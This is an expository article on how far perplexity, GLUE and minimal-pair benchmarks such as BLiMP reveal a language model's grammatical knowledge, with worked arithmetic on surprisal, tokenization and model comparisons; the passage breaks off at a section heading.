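# What perplexity and GLUE scores can and cannot show about a language model's grammatical knowledge

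## The claim and the measures it is about

A language model assigns probabilities to words or strings of words. An autoregressive model, such as OpenAI's GPT-2, works from left to right. After "The cats annoy", it gives every word in its vocabulary some probability of coming next. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each of its words in turn. A masked model, such as Google's BERT, fills in hidden words and can use the text on both sides of the gap. Nobody tells either kind of model what a subject or a verb is. Any grammatical knowledge it has is a by-product of learning to predict text, so researchers have to test how much it has.

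For a long time, researchers ranked language models mainly by two figures. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks with a single average score. In 2020 Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues argued in *BLiMP* that neither figure gives a detailed view of a model's grammar, and they offered their own test, also called BLiMP. All three are still in use. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) describes perplexity as a standard metric. According to the list in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), the 2026 evaluation for BabyLM, a yearly competition in training language models on small amounts of text, combines BLiMP with tasks from GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE.

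### Pretraining and WikiText-103

Models like BERT are trained in two stages, and half of the case against GLUE depends on the difference between them. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict words in a large body of raw text. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) used 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. They picked 15 percent of the tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model predicts) at random, hid most of those, and adjusted the model's parameters so that it predicted the originals better.

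Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts held-out text of the same sort it was trained on. It is the exponential of the model's average negative log-probability per token, and lower is better. The BLiMP paper names WikiText-103 as the typical dataset. Merity, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models*, built it from Wikipedia articles that the site's editors had rated Good or Featured. The training set has 28,475 articles with about 103 million tokens, and the validation and test sets have 60 articles each. The researchers kept capitals and punctuation, which are missing from the usual version of the Penn Treebank, an older dataset, and they kept articles whole so that a model could draw on earlier paragraphs.

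The test text is carefully edited prose, so it contains almost no ungrammatical sentences. Perplexity on it therefore reflects the probability a model gives to grammatical sentences, with almost no ungrammatical ones for comparison.

### Fine-tuning and GLUE

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on labelled examples of one task. For each GLUE task, Devlin and colleagues added a small classification layer to the pretrained BERT, then trained both BERT and the new layer for three passes over the task's training examples, updating every parameter. The BERT that classifies film reviews and the BERT that detects paraphrases are therefore different models that started from the same pretrained one, and a GLUE score averages the results of all these models.

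Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled the nine English tasks in GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) from existing datasets. Several of the tasks require judging whether one sentence entails another, meaning that the second must be true whenever the first is.

| Task | What the model decides | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | whether a sentence from the linguistics literature is acceptable English | 8,500 |
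| SST-2 | whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 67,000 |
| MRPC | whether two sentences from the news mean the same | 3,700 |
| QQP | whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 364,000 |
| STS-B | how similar two sentences are in meaning, from 1 to 5 | 5,700 |
| MNLI | whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither | 393,000 |
| QNLI | whether a sentence from Wikipedia contains the answer to a question | 105,000 |
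| RTE | whether one sentence entails another | 2,500 |
| WNLI | whether a sentence entails a copy of itself with a noun in place of a pronoun | 634 |

GLUE's public leaderboard ranks systems by the plain average of their task scores. Only CoLA directly tests whether sentences are well formed, so it makes up a ninth of the total. In the BERT paper, the larger BERT model averaged 82.1 and OpenAI's first GPT averaged 75.1 (both averages leave out WNLI). CoLA had the widest gap of any task, 60.5 against 45.4, but accounted for only about 1.7 of the 7 points between the averages. The rest came from tasks such as paraphrase, sentiment and entailment.

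Models soon did so well on GLUE that *SuperGLUE* (2019) described it as no longer a suitable measure of progress and proposed harder tasks. The BabyLM organisers still use four of GLUE's nine tasks (MNLI, QQP, MRPC and RTE), but their fine-tuning list does not include CoLA.

### Phenomena, judgements and minimal pairs

A grammatical phenomenon is one regularity of a language. English present-tense verbs agree in number with their subjects, so speakers accept "The cats annoy Tim" and reject "The cats annoys Tim". The word "ever" needs a negation or something like it nearby, which is why "The truck has ever tipped over" sounds wrong. Question words cannot move out of certain structures, which linguists call islands, so speakers accept "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" but not "Whose should Tonya wear hat?"

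A speaker's verdict on such a sentence is an acceptability judgement. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018) explains how linguists conventionally distinguish acceptability, which is determined by native speakers' intuitions, from grammaticality, which is determined by a formal grammar. The grammar is a theory of the data that speakers' judgements provide. When the three compiled CoLA, they left out examples that break only a rule people have to be taught, such as the one against ending a sentence with a preposition. Judgements also vary somewhat between people. Five doctoral students in linguistics, all native speakers, agreed with CoLA's labels on an average of 86.1 percent of a 200-sentence sample.

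A minimal pair is two nearly identical sentences, one acceptable and one not, that differ in a single grammatical respect, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". Both sentences have the same topic and nouns, so these can't be the reason if a model gives one sentence a higher probability. BLiMP consists of many thousands of such pairs, sorted into 12 grammatical phenomena.

### The argument against perplexity and GLUE

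The argument itself takes up only a few lines in the background section of the BLiMP paper. Warstadt and colleagues recount how the field moved from models that count short word sequences to LSTMs, which are networks that read a text word by word, and then to Transformers, the design behind both GPT-2 and BERT. Through all this, they note, perplexity on large datasets like WikiText-103 remained the main yardstick, and it "cannot give detailed insight into these models' knowledge of grammar". GLUE they rate higher. They call it the more informative of the two, and then fault it on two counts. That makes three charges:

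1. Perplexity gives no detail about grammar.
2. GLUE does not cover grammatical phenomena broadly.
3. A GLUE score need not reflect what the model knew before fine-tuning adapted it to the task.

These are not equally strong claims, and different evidence would count against each.

The charge against perplexity is that it does not show which grammatical phenomena a model has mastered. This would hold even if models with lower perplexity had better grammar on the whole. Rebutting it would require predicting the scores on separate phenomena from perplexity alone. Work by Merity and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. They gave an LSTM an extra component that can copy a word from the previous 100 words, and its perplexity on the Penn Treebank's test text fell from 80.6 to 70.9. The improvement was largest on rare words, and the model used the component heavily for surnames like Rosenthal,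 which occurs three times in the training text. Predictions of common words improved too, so some of the improvement may have come from elsewhere. But better guessing of surnames lowers perplexity just as better verb agreement would, and the two perplexity figures do not show how much each contributed.

The criticism about coverage fits GLUE's average score better than it fits the benchmark as a whole. CoLA, one of GLUE's tasks, draws 10,657 sentences from 23 textbooks, articles and other linguistic works, and its creators tagged the development set for 15 broad classes of construction. The leaderboard reduces all of this to one number. Wang and colleagues also wrote a separate diagnostic set of 1,100 entailment examples, tagged for phenomena such as relative clauses and double negation, and kept its results out of the average. Two of their baseline models, which differed only in how they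 represented words, scored 21 and 20 overall on this set, where 100 is perfect. On double negation they scored 4 and 42, and on negation within a word, as in "unhappy", they scored 53 and 20. Anyone who looked past the average in 2018 could therefore get detailed results from GLUE, but these concerned what sentences imply rather than whether they are well formed.

The objection about fine-tuning is the most cautiously worded, since it claims only that a score "need not" reflect prior knowledge and allows that many scores do. The BLiMP paper develops it for CoLA, where it is strongest. A model has to be trained on thousands of sentences labeled "acceptable" or "unacceptable" before anyone can score it, and the paper argues that one then can't tell what the model already knew from what it learned from the labels. The objection doesn't apply to perplexity, which researchers compute on the pretrained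 model without fine-tuning. Oddly, the paper still ranks GLUE above perplexity and doesn't explain why. The likeliest reason is that GLUE reports several figures, including one for acceptability. The paper's conclusion presents BLiMP as a complement to metrics like perplexity, and BLiMP also has an overall score that averages over its more detailed results.

### What it means for a model to know a phenomenon

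Warstadt and colleagues use "linguistic knowledge" to mean a network's ability to encode grammatical concepts in its internal representations. A test on sentences has to use behaviour as its criterion. By that criterion, a model has knowledge of a grammatical phenomenon if it systematically gives the acceptable form a higher probability than the unacceptable one, including in sentences that were not in its training data.

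"Systematically" means that a model must get more than the easy cases right. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) uses the example "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". A model that merely matched the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinet", would favour "is", while one that has learned agreement should favour "are". The condition about new sentences is there to exclude success from memory. A model may prefer "The cats annoy" because that string, or something close to it, was in its training text. For this reason the BLiMP paper warns against reading a good score as proof of human-like knowledge. It suggests also testing models with invented words, because a model with an abstract notion of number should handle agreement with a noun that nobody has used before.

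They call the results of their own test "indirect evidence", which is apt because we observe only probabilities, and a sentence's probability depends on much besides grammar, including its length and how rare its words are. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, treat it as the joint product of how likely the message is and whether the sentence expresses it correctly. In their toy example, GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", because people on Earth seldom mention several moons. This is hardly evidence that GPT-2 lacks agreement. But it does show that a preference is informative only when the two sentences carry nearly the same message, and even then we are inferring grammar from the probabilities.

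Asking a model directly whether a sentence is grammatical tests more than its grammar, because the model must also understand the question. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It would know sentence structure just as well but would be unable to answer. They conclude that such questions systematically underestimate what models have learned.

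### Why it matters

By 2025 the stronger models had little trouble with basic English grammar; *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) reports high BLiMP scores across the open-weight models in its sample. The question matters more for small models and for less common constructions. For example, someone choosing between two small models for a grammar checker wants to know which one handles agreement across a long clause, and can't learn that from two similar perplexities.

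Separate scores for each construction also help explain a model's errors. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026), a small GPT-2 trained on 100 million tokens of web text scored below chance on nine of BLiMP's 67 sets of sentence pairs. The researchers added synthetic examples of those constructions to the training text and took the results as strong evidence that the model had seen too few of them, rather than that its architecture was limited. Not every score improved, and one fell from 49.0 percent to 46.0. But the researchers needed a score for each construction to know which examples to add.

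Language models also offer a way to probe how people learn language. Linguists have argued for decades over whether children hear enough speech to work out its grammar, or whether the evidence is so thin that some of the knowledge must be innate. The argument for innateness is called the poverty of the stimulus. Warstadt and colleagues reason that if a learner without built-in grammar acquires a phenomenon from text alone, that is indirect evidence about whether humans need innate knowledge of it. An average score is close to useless here because the dispute concerns particular constructions. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) tests models on several of them. One model trained on the smallest dataset averaged 58.3 percent, but it scored 76.8 percent on islands formed by embedded questions and 25.6 percent, far below chance, on islands formed by complex noun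 phrases.

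## Reading a perplexity figure

### From token probabilities to one number

Perplexity condenses the probabilities that an autoregressive model gives to the tokens of a test text into a single figure. If the text has N tokens and their probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = exp( −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N )

A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability. With natural logarithms, surprisal is measured in nats. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a surprisal of 6.91 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal. A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

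Suppose a model gives the four words of "The cats annoy Tim" the probabilities 0.2, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.0005. Their surprisals are 1.61, 6.91, 6.21 and 7.60 nats, which average 5.58, so the perplexity is about 266. That is high because the sentence has no preceding context. In the middle of an article about Tim and his cats, the same words would be much easier to predict.

The surprisal of "annoy" reflects how well the model predicts both the verb and its form. Suppose "annoy" and "annoys" together have a probability of 0.0021, and "annoy" has 95 percent of that. Then the choice of verb contributes 6.17 nats and the choice of form only 0.05, even though agreement matters more at this word than at any other in the sentence.

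### What one grammatical choice is worth

Take two models that differ only in verb agreement. The first has a perplexity of 20 and gives the right form 95 percent of the probability that the two forms share. The second splits that probability evenly, as a model with no notion of agreement would. At each verb where the choice arises, the second model's surprisal is higher by log(0.95/0.5), or 0.64 nats, and everywhere else the two are equal. If the choice arises at a fraction f of all tokens, the second model's perplexity is

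20 × (0.95 / 0.5)^f

With one such verb in 1,000 tokens, the perplexity rises from 20.00 to about 20.01, and with one in 20 tokens, it rises to about 20.65. The larger rise comes entirely from the change in test text, because each model's ability to predict agreement is the same in both cases.

Perplexity also depends on how much probability the model gives the right form at each choice. A third model might have learned the rule backwards and give the right form only 5 percent. Its perplexity would be 20.06 with one such verb in every 1,000 tokens and 23.17 with one in every 20. A serious fault therefore raises perplexity noticeably if it is frequent, but a rare fault barely changes it, however serious it is.

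These changes are also small next to ordinary improvements in prediction. If a model gave every token a probability one percent higher, its perplexity would fall from 20 to 19.80. That drop is about 15 times the change from losing agreement altogether in the one-in-1,000 case, so it would hide the loss.

Small contributions from individual constructions add up. If a model were guessing on a hundred constructions, each of which came up once in 5,000 tokens, its perplexity would be 20.26 instead of 20, whichever hundred they were.

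### How often real constructions occur

The frequencies above are invented, but real ones are available. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied which training sentences help a model learn a construction that those sentences do not contain. They first had to find the sentences that do contain it, so they ran filters for 15 BLiMP constructions over 2.44 million sentences of English Wikipedia and recorded the share that matched.

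The table converts some of those shares into rough rates per token, assuming one instance per matching sentence and 24.3 tokens per sentence. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that average sentence length for a different Wikipedia corpus. The last column repeats the calculation above for each construction. It shows the perplexity of a model that guesses only on that construction, if an otherwise identical model that gives the right form a probability of 95 percent has a perplexity of 20.

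| Construction | Share of sentences | Roughly once in | Perplexity if the model guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb after a subject with a prepositional phrase ("A sketch of lights doesn't appear") | 18.30% | 130 tokens | 20.10 |
| Verb after a subject with a relative clause ("Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer") | 2.82% | 860 tokens | 20.015 |
| Quantifier after "there is" or "there are" ("There aren't many lights darkening") | 1.17% | 2,100 tokens | 20.006 |
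| "Ever" or a similar word after a negation ("Those banks had not ever lied") | 0.52% | 4,700 tokens | 20.003 |
| "Ever" or a similar word after "only" ("Only Bill would ever complain") | 0.09% | 27,000 tokens | 20.0005 |
| "Ever" or a similar word in a question ("Should I ever join?") | 0.01% | 240,000 tokens | 20.00005 |

The shares are approximate, and the first is probably too high for this purpose. Its filter matches any subject with a prepositional phrase before the verb, whatever the tense, but English verbs other than "be" show number only in the present. "The sketch of lights disappeared" would match, even though "disappeared" has the same form with a plural subject. Some of the other filters match too few sentences. The one for agreement between words like "this" and their nouns matched only 0.47 percent, because it counts only nouns in BLiMP's vocabulary.

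Agreement as a whole is much more common than any one row suggests. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020), a study of how models improve as their training text grows, notes that many sentences contain several instances of agreement, while dependencies between question words and the gaps they leave are comparatively rare. So the one-in-20 calculation fits agreement in general better, and most of the other phenomena that linguists care about are rarer than the one-in-1,000 calculation assumes.

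Some constructions are so rare that a test text may barely contain them. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) counts "let alone", "much less", "never mind" and "not to mention" in the 100-million-word training set of the BabyLM competition. Together they occur in 2,312 sentences, or about one for every 43,000 words. WikiText-103's training articles average about 3,600 tokens, so its 60 test articles should total somewhat over 200,000 tokens. At the Wikipedia rate, a text of that size would contain about one question with "ever". A model could get that question completely wrong, and nobody could tell from its perplexity.

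A perplexity figure describes a model's performance on a particular text, so the choice of text determines how much each construction affects the score. An encyclopedia has few questions and film dialogue has many, so the same weakness with questions would raise a model's perplexity more on film dialogue.

### Why different vocabularies give different figures

The N in the formula is the number of tokens, and models divide text into tokens differently. One model may treat "unhappiness" as a single token while another splits it into "un", "happi" and "ness". Suppose two models each give a 100-word passage the same total probability, with a surprisal of 500 nats. The first model treats every word as one token, so its average surprisal is 5 nats per token and its perplexity is about 148. The second divides the passage into 130 tokens, so its average is about 3.85 nats and its perplexity about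 47. The second model's perplexity is about a third of the first's, even though both predicted the passage equally well.

To compare models with different vocabularies, one can divide the total log-probability of a passage by its number of words or characters, which doesn't depend on the vocabulary. In their 2020 comparison of 20 combinations of model type and training-set size, Hu and colleagues divided by the number of words for GPT-2, their only model that works with pieces of words. One can also convert a published per-piece perplexity to a per-word one if one knows the number of pieces per word. With 1.3 pieces per word, a per-piece perplexity of 47 becomes 47 raised to the power of 1.3, or about 148 per word. Without that ratio, the per-piece and per-word figures can't be compared.

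Word-based models raise a different problem, which the conversion does not solve. They have a fixed list of words and replace anything else with a marker for unknown words. Predicting the marker is much easier than predicting the word. If a model gives the marker a probability of 0.05, its loss is 3.0 nats. A model with the surname "Rosenthal" in its vocabulary might give the name a probability of 0.0001, for a loss of 9.2 nats. The second model gets the worse figure because its task is harder. The difference of 6.2 nats is about ten times the difference made by the choice between "annoy" and "annoys".

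Hu and colleagues ran into this problem because they trained word-based models on newswire corpora of four sizes. They treated a word as unknown if it occurred fewer than twice in the training text, so the vocabulary grew with the corpus, from about 24,000 words to about 170,000. The larger vocabularies include words that never occur in the smallest model's test text, and any probability a model gives those words is taken from words that do occur. The researchers concluded that if the model with more training text has the lower perplexity, it predicts better, but if it has the higher perplexity, the comparison doesn't show which model predicts better.

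In their own figures, an LSTM variant whose design favours nested structure reached a perplexity of 54.00 after training on about 5 million tokens and 56.37 after training on 14 million. The second vocabulary was nearly twice the size of the first, which alone could account for the difference, so the higher perplexity does not show that the extra text did harm.

Vocabulary also affects comparisons between single sentences. To find which of two sentences a model rates as more probable, one can compare their total log-probabilities or their averages per token. Totals favour shorter sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that averaging replaces this bias with another, which depends on how the vocabulary divides words. In their vocabulary, "himself" is two tokens, while the other reflexive pronouns are one. They tested their largest model on 1,000 pairs that test the choice of pronoun,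 such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The right sentence scored higher in 75.0 percent of the pairs by total and in 62.1 percent by average. With the original GPT-2, which has a different vocabulary, both methods gave 67.3 percent, as they must if the two sentences in each pair have the same number of tokens.

Before comparing two published perplexities, a reader should check that both use the same test text, the same unit of normalization, and the same treatment of unknown words. Papers don't always give these details, and without them, a modest difference between two models may have nothing to do with either model's predictions.

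### Masked models need a substitute

BERT and other masked models have no perplexity in the ordinary sense. Perplexity is calculated from the probability of the whole text, which a left-to-right model gives as the product of each word's probability given the words before it. A masked model predicts each word from the words on both sides, so multiplying its probabilities does not give the probability of the text.

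Multiplying a masked model's probabilities for each word can make a text look far more probable than it is. Take "San Francisco". Reading from left to right, a model might give "San" a probability of 0.0005 and then "Francisco" a probability of 0.5, for a total surprisal (negative log probability) of 8.3 nats. A masked model would give "San" a very high probability when "Francisco" is visible, say 0.99, and might give "Francisco" 0.5 when "San" is visible. Multiplying those two would give a total of only 0.7 nats, which would imply that about half of all two-word texts are "San Francisco". The total is too low because each word was predicted with the other already visible.

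To score a sentence with a masked model, researchers hide each token in turn and add up the log-probabilities the model gives the hidden tokens. The sum is called a pseudo-log-likelihood. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* uses Julian Salazar and colleagues' version of this method to determine which sentence in a BLiMP pair a masked model scores higher. Researchers can also convert the sum into a pseudo-perplexity, which is useful for comparing masked models that share a vocabulary. It will be far lower than an autoregressive model's perplexity on the same text, but the difference is not evidence of which model is better.

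Pseudo-perplexity, the substitute for perplexity in masked models, also weights grammar differently. In "The cats annoy Tim", an autoregressive model can use agreement only once, when it predicts the verb. A masked model can use it twice, since "cats" helps to predict "annoy" and "annoy" helps to predict "cats". Agreement therefore probably counts for more in a pseudo-perplexity. Words split into several pieces have the opposite effect, because a model given two pieces of "unhappiness" can easily predict the third.

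### What goes into the probability of a sentence

So far the calculation has treated grammar as one small component of surprisal. In 2025 Hu and colleagues, a partly different team from the one that compared models in 2020, worked out more generally how grammar enters into the probability of a sentence. They imagine that a writer first has a message in mind and then puts it into words, usually correctly but sometimes with an error. The probability of a string of words s is then

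P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

The sum runs over every possible message m and both values of g, which is 1 if the writer expresses the message grammatically and 0 if there is an error. P(m) is the probability that someone would want to convey the message, P(g | m) is the probability that they express it with or without an error, and P(s | m, g) is the probability that the result is the string s. A message includes the choice among equivalent wordings, so "Sam gave the children presents" and "Sam gave presents to the children" count as two messages. The researchers can therefore assume that each message has exactly one correct sentence.

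They also assume that errors are rare and mostly small. Call the probability of an error ε, and let K be the number of different errors a writer could make at any one step. The equation then reduces to two approximations:

for a grammatical sentence, P(s) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(m)

for a sentence with one error, P(s′) ≈ (ε / K) × (the total probability of the messages whose correct sentences are one error away)

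Both contain the probability of a message. The only trace of grammar is in the factors 1 − ε and ε/K.

The moon example covers the eight strings that combine "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". GPT-2 gave these three a lower average surprisal than the other five, even though it gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a lower surprisal than "The moons emerge".

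A made-up example shows how that preference can arise in a model with good grammar. Suppose the message about one particular moon is 1,000 times as likely as the message about several moons, and ε/K is 0.01. "The moon emerge" is one error away from both "The moon emerges" and "The moons emerge", but almost all of its probability comes from the first. This makes it about ten times as likely as "The moons emerge", the correct sentence about several moons. "The moon emerges" is still about 100 times as likely as "The moon emerge", because the message is the same in both and its probability cancels out.

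The first approximation has a consequence for perplexity that is not in the paper. In carefully edited text nearly every sentence is grammatical, so its probability is (1 − ε) × P(m). Grammar can affect this probability only through 1 − ε, where ε is now the share of probability that the model gives to garbled versions of what it expects. If that share is half, the model gives each correct sentence half the probability it should, which adds 0.69 nats to the loss per sentence. Spread over 24 tokens, that raises a perplexity of 20 to only about 20.6, even though half the sentences the model generated would contain a mistake. The rest of the perplexity depends on how well the model predicts what people say and which words they choose.

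### Sentences without a partner

If a sentence's probability depends this much on its message, probability alone should be a poor guide to whether the sentence is grammatical. Hu and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B on English sentences from five datasets, including BLiMP and CoLA. They pooled all the sentences, ignoring which belonged together, and used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well a score based on probability separated the grammatical ones from the rest. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

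No score exceeded 0.75. In ordinary comparisons within pairs, the same models chose correctly about 80 percent of the time. Both figures give the chance that a model ranks a grammatical sentence above an ungrammatical one, but the ungrammatical sentence is picked at random for the first figure and is a near copy for the second. The size of the gap is only a rough guide, because CoLA has no pairs and so the two figures don't come from exactly the same sentences.

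The researchers tried five scores. One was the total log-probability, and two compared that total with the probability of drawing the same words at random. The other two, which consistently did best, were the average log-probability per token and a version of that average that corrects for how common each token is. A sentence's perplexity is the exponential of the negative of the plain average, so perplexity was among the best of these simple measures for sorting single sentences, though it still did not sort them well.

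A further result supports the explanation in terms of messages. Across pairs in English and Chinese, the log-probabilities of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences were correlated. If a sentence described something likely, it had a high probability even when it contained a mistake. The correlation was generally weaker for pairs whose sentences differed more in meaning. There would be no such correlation if models gave all ungrammatical sentences a uniformly low probability.

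A model can almost always write grammatical sentences and still be unable to sort them from ungrammatical ones by probability. Ungrammatical strings can have a small share of the total probability while individual ones are still more probable than a great many correct sentences. Some overlap in probability is unavoidable. Grammatical sentences can be any length, so there are infinitely many of them, and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Any ungrammatical string with a probability above zero must therefore be more probable than infinitely many grammatical sentences. Critics of testing models with pairs have treated the overlap as a failure of the models, but by this reasoning even an ideal model would show it.

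Noam Chomsky made this point in *Syntactic Structures* (1957). He observed that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is nonsense but clearly grammatical, while the same words in reverse order, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", are not grammatical. He predicted that a ranking of word sequences by how closely they statistically approximate English would have "both grammatical and ungrammatical sequences scattered throughout the list". The 2025 paper explains why. The first sentence is improbable because hardly anyone would mean it. The reversed version is many errors away from any correct sentence, and each error multiplies its probability by another small factor, ε/K. The first should therefore rank above the second, but both are near the bottom of the list, below many ordinary sentences that contain a mistake.

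The 2020 comparison of models also gave Chomsky's sentence as one reason for doubting perplexity. Even a model with flawless grammar would have a very high perplexity on a book full of such sentences, because it would correctly assign them low probabilities. Chomsky's sentence itself is no longer a good test, because linguists have quoted it so often since 1957 that a model may have memorised it.

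### Low perplexity and wrong predictions

Perplexity has a weakness even as a measure of prediction. Developers often train several models, or save one model at several points in training, and keep whichever has the lowest perplexity. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove that this method of model selection can pick the wrong model.

Their proof concerns a simple task in which the model reads a string of zeros and ones and has to copy it. Suppose a left-to-right Transformer can copy some string correctly and confidently however long the string gets. They prove that, at every sufficiently large length, there is another string that the model copies incorrectly but with almost the same perplexity. If the model is completely certain about the first string, its perplexity on the second approaches 1, the best possible value, as the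 strings get longer.

The second string is the first with one digit changed. Earlier work on Transformers had shown that, under conditions that most current models meet, changing a single digit in a very long input barely affects the output. So the model still produces the original string, which is now wrong in one place. The surprisal of that error is high but limited, because the proof assumes that the software never lets a probability fall to zero. A surprisal of 20 nats adds 0.02 to the average over 1,000 digits and 0.0002 over 100,000. Averaging hides a rare construction in the same way. When the researchers asked Google's Gemma 3 4B to copy strings of zeros with and without a final 1, the results were noisier but followed the same trend.

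Averaging over a long text is only part of the problem. Perplexity rewards a model for being right and also for being no more confident than it should be, and these two can conflict. In a simplified case, a model chooses between two answers, is right in a fraction a of cases, and always gives its chosen answer the probability c. Its average surprisal is

−a × log c − (1 − a) × log(1 − c)

A model that is right 90 percent of the time and always 99 percent confident has a perplexity of 1.60. Another that is right 85 percent of the time and always 85 percent confident has a perplexity of 1.53. The less accurate model has the lower, and therefore better, perplexity because the measure heavily penalizes the first model's confident mistakes.

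How well perplexity tracks correct answers seems to depend on the test data. In an experiment on one artificial task, Veličković and colleagues trained a small Transformer to decide whether a string has an odd number of ones, saving a version every 100 training steps. On new strings of up to 16 digits, the length used in training, versions with lower perplexity gave better answers, with a correlation of −0.94 between log-perplexity and the score for correct answers. On strings of 128 digits the correlation was positive, so versions with worse perplexity tended to give better answers. The most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities.

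The researchers tested correct prediction, not any grammatical phenomenon, since a zero or a one is well formed anywhere in the string. But the same arithmetic applies to verb forms. A model that gives the right form a probability of 60 percent at every verb always ranks it first, with a loss of 0.51 nats per verb. A model that gives the right form 99 percent at nine verbs out of ten and 1 percent at the tenth has an average loss of 0.47 nats. The second model has lower perplexity even though it gets one verb in ten wrong and the first gets none wrong.

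## Comparing perplexity with scores on grammar tests

Because perplexity is an average, it can hide a model's weakness in grammar, especially in rare constructions. Researchers have tested how much this matters by computing both perplexity and a grammar score for the same models. Among models of the same design, one with a far lower perplexity usually has a better grammar score too. But models with similar perplexities can have grammar scores eight or more points apart, and sometimes the model that predicts text worse does better on grammar.

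### Twenty models and 34 test suites

Most later work on this question refers back to the 2020 comparison by Hu and colleagues. They trained five kinds of model on newswire text:

- an n-gram model, which predicts a word from counts of sequences of up to five words
- an ordinary LSTM
- an ON-LSTM, the variant whose design favours nested structure
- a recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG), which produces a sentence together with its parse tree, a diagram of how the words group into phrases
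- GPT-2, a Transformer, which they trained from scratch instead of using OpenAI's finished model

The RNNG needs a parse tree for every training sentence, which an automatic parser supplied. The researchers trained the other four kinds of model on text alone. They trained each of the five kinds on sets of about 1, 5, 14 and 42 million tokens, for a total of 20 models.

Their grammar tests come in 34 suites, most with 20 to 30 items, and each item compares versions of the same sentence. One suite uses sentences like "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home". People stumble at "found" because until then they take "kicked" for the main verb. They stumble less if "kicked" is replaced with "forgotten" or "who was kicked". To pass the item, a model must likewise have lower surprisal at "found" with "forgotten" than with "kicked", and with "who was kicked" than with "kicked" alone.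 Replacing "kicked" with "forgotten" must also make less difference when "who was" is there.

The syntactic generalization (SG) score is the share of items a model passes in each suite, averaged over the suites. To pass most items, a model must get several comparisons right, so guessing scores about 25 percent, compared with 50 percent on BLiMP. The suites cover 16 of the 47 phenomena in a standard syntax textbook. Some suites test expectations about structure more than grammaticality. For example, all the versions of the sentence about the child are grammatical.

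These are the perplexities of the 20 models on the same held-out text:

| Training text | GPT-2 | ON-LSTM | LSTM | RNNG | n-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M tokens | 529.90 | 71.76 | 98.19 | 122.46 | 240.21 |
| 5M tokens | 183.10 | 54.00 | 65.52 | 86.72 | 158.60 |
| 14M tokens | 37.04 | 56.37 | 59.05 | 71.12 | 125.58 |
| 42M tokens | 32.14 | 56.38 | 57.09 | 69.57 | 106.09 |

Perplexities are safest to compare within a row of the table, because the word-based vocabularies grew with the training text. Trained on 42 million tokens, the LSTM reached a perplexity of 57.09 and the RNNG 69.57. Both learned from the same sentences with the same vocabulary, so the LSTM's lower perplexity makes it clearly the better model by that measure. But the RNNG did better on the grammar suites. Although the paper plots the SG scores without giving the numbers, it reports that the confidence intervals for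 the two designs did not overlap when scores were averaged over the four training sets. One model trained on parse trees scored as well as a purely sequential model trained on about 100 times as much text.

For GPT-2, however, perplexity and SG scores improved together. Of the neural models, it was the worst on both measures with the two smaller training sets and the best on both with the two larger ones. Hu and colleagues suggest that grammar tests can reveal information that "may be orthogonal to perplexity". That suggestion fits the comparison between designs much better than it fits GPT-2's results.

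### How much the setup explains

The researchers list several reasons for caution. Their GPT-2 models used a vocabulary of word pieces that OpenAI had derived from a far larger body of text, so the vocabulary carried some information from that text into the models. To see how much this mattered, they also trained GPT-2 on whole words. Its perplexity was still good, but its SG score fell sharply. This would be the clearest example of good perplexity without a similarly good SG score, because the model's design and training text stayed the same. However, the researchers call this work preliminary and give no figures.

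GPT-2's poor results on the smaller training sets may also be weak evidence about Transformers in general. GPT-2 had 124 million parameters regardless of training set size, while the smallest LSTM had 13 million, and the researchers suspect that GPT-2 was too large for so little text.

The RNNG's perplexity is less exact than the LSTM's. An RNNG's probability for a sentence is the sum of the probabilities of all the trees the sentence could have. There are too many trees to add up, so the researchers kept only the most promising ones when they computed surprisals. Leaving trees out can only lower the total, which raises perplexity. If they computed perplexity in the same way, the RNNG's 69.57 is somewhat too high, and the LSTM's real advantage in prediction is smaller than 12 points.

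Unlike ordinary language models, the RNNG was also trained on parse trees, which mark where each phrase begins and ends. Many of the suites test something close to this, so it is less surprising that the RNNG has better grammar than its perplexity suggests.

### Tests with a shared vocabulary

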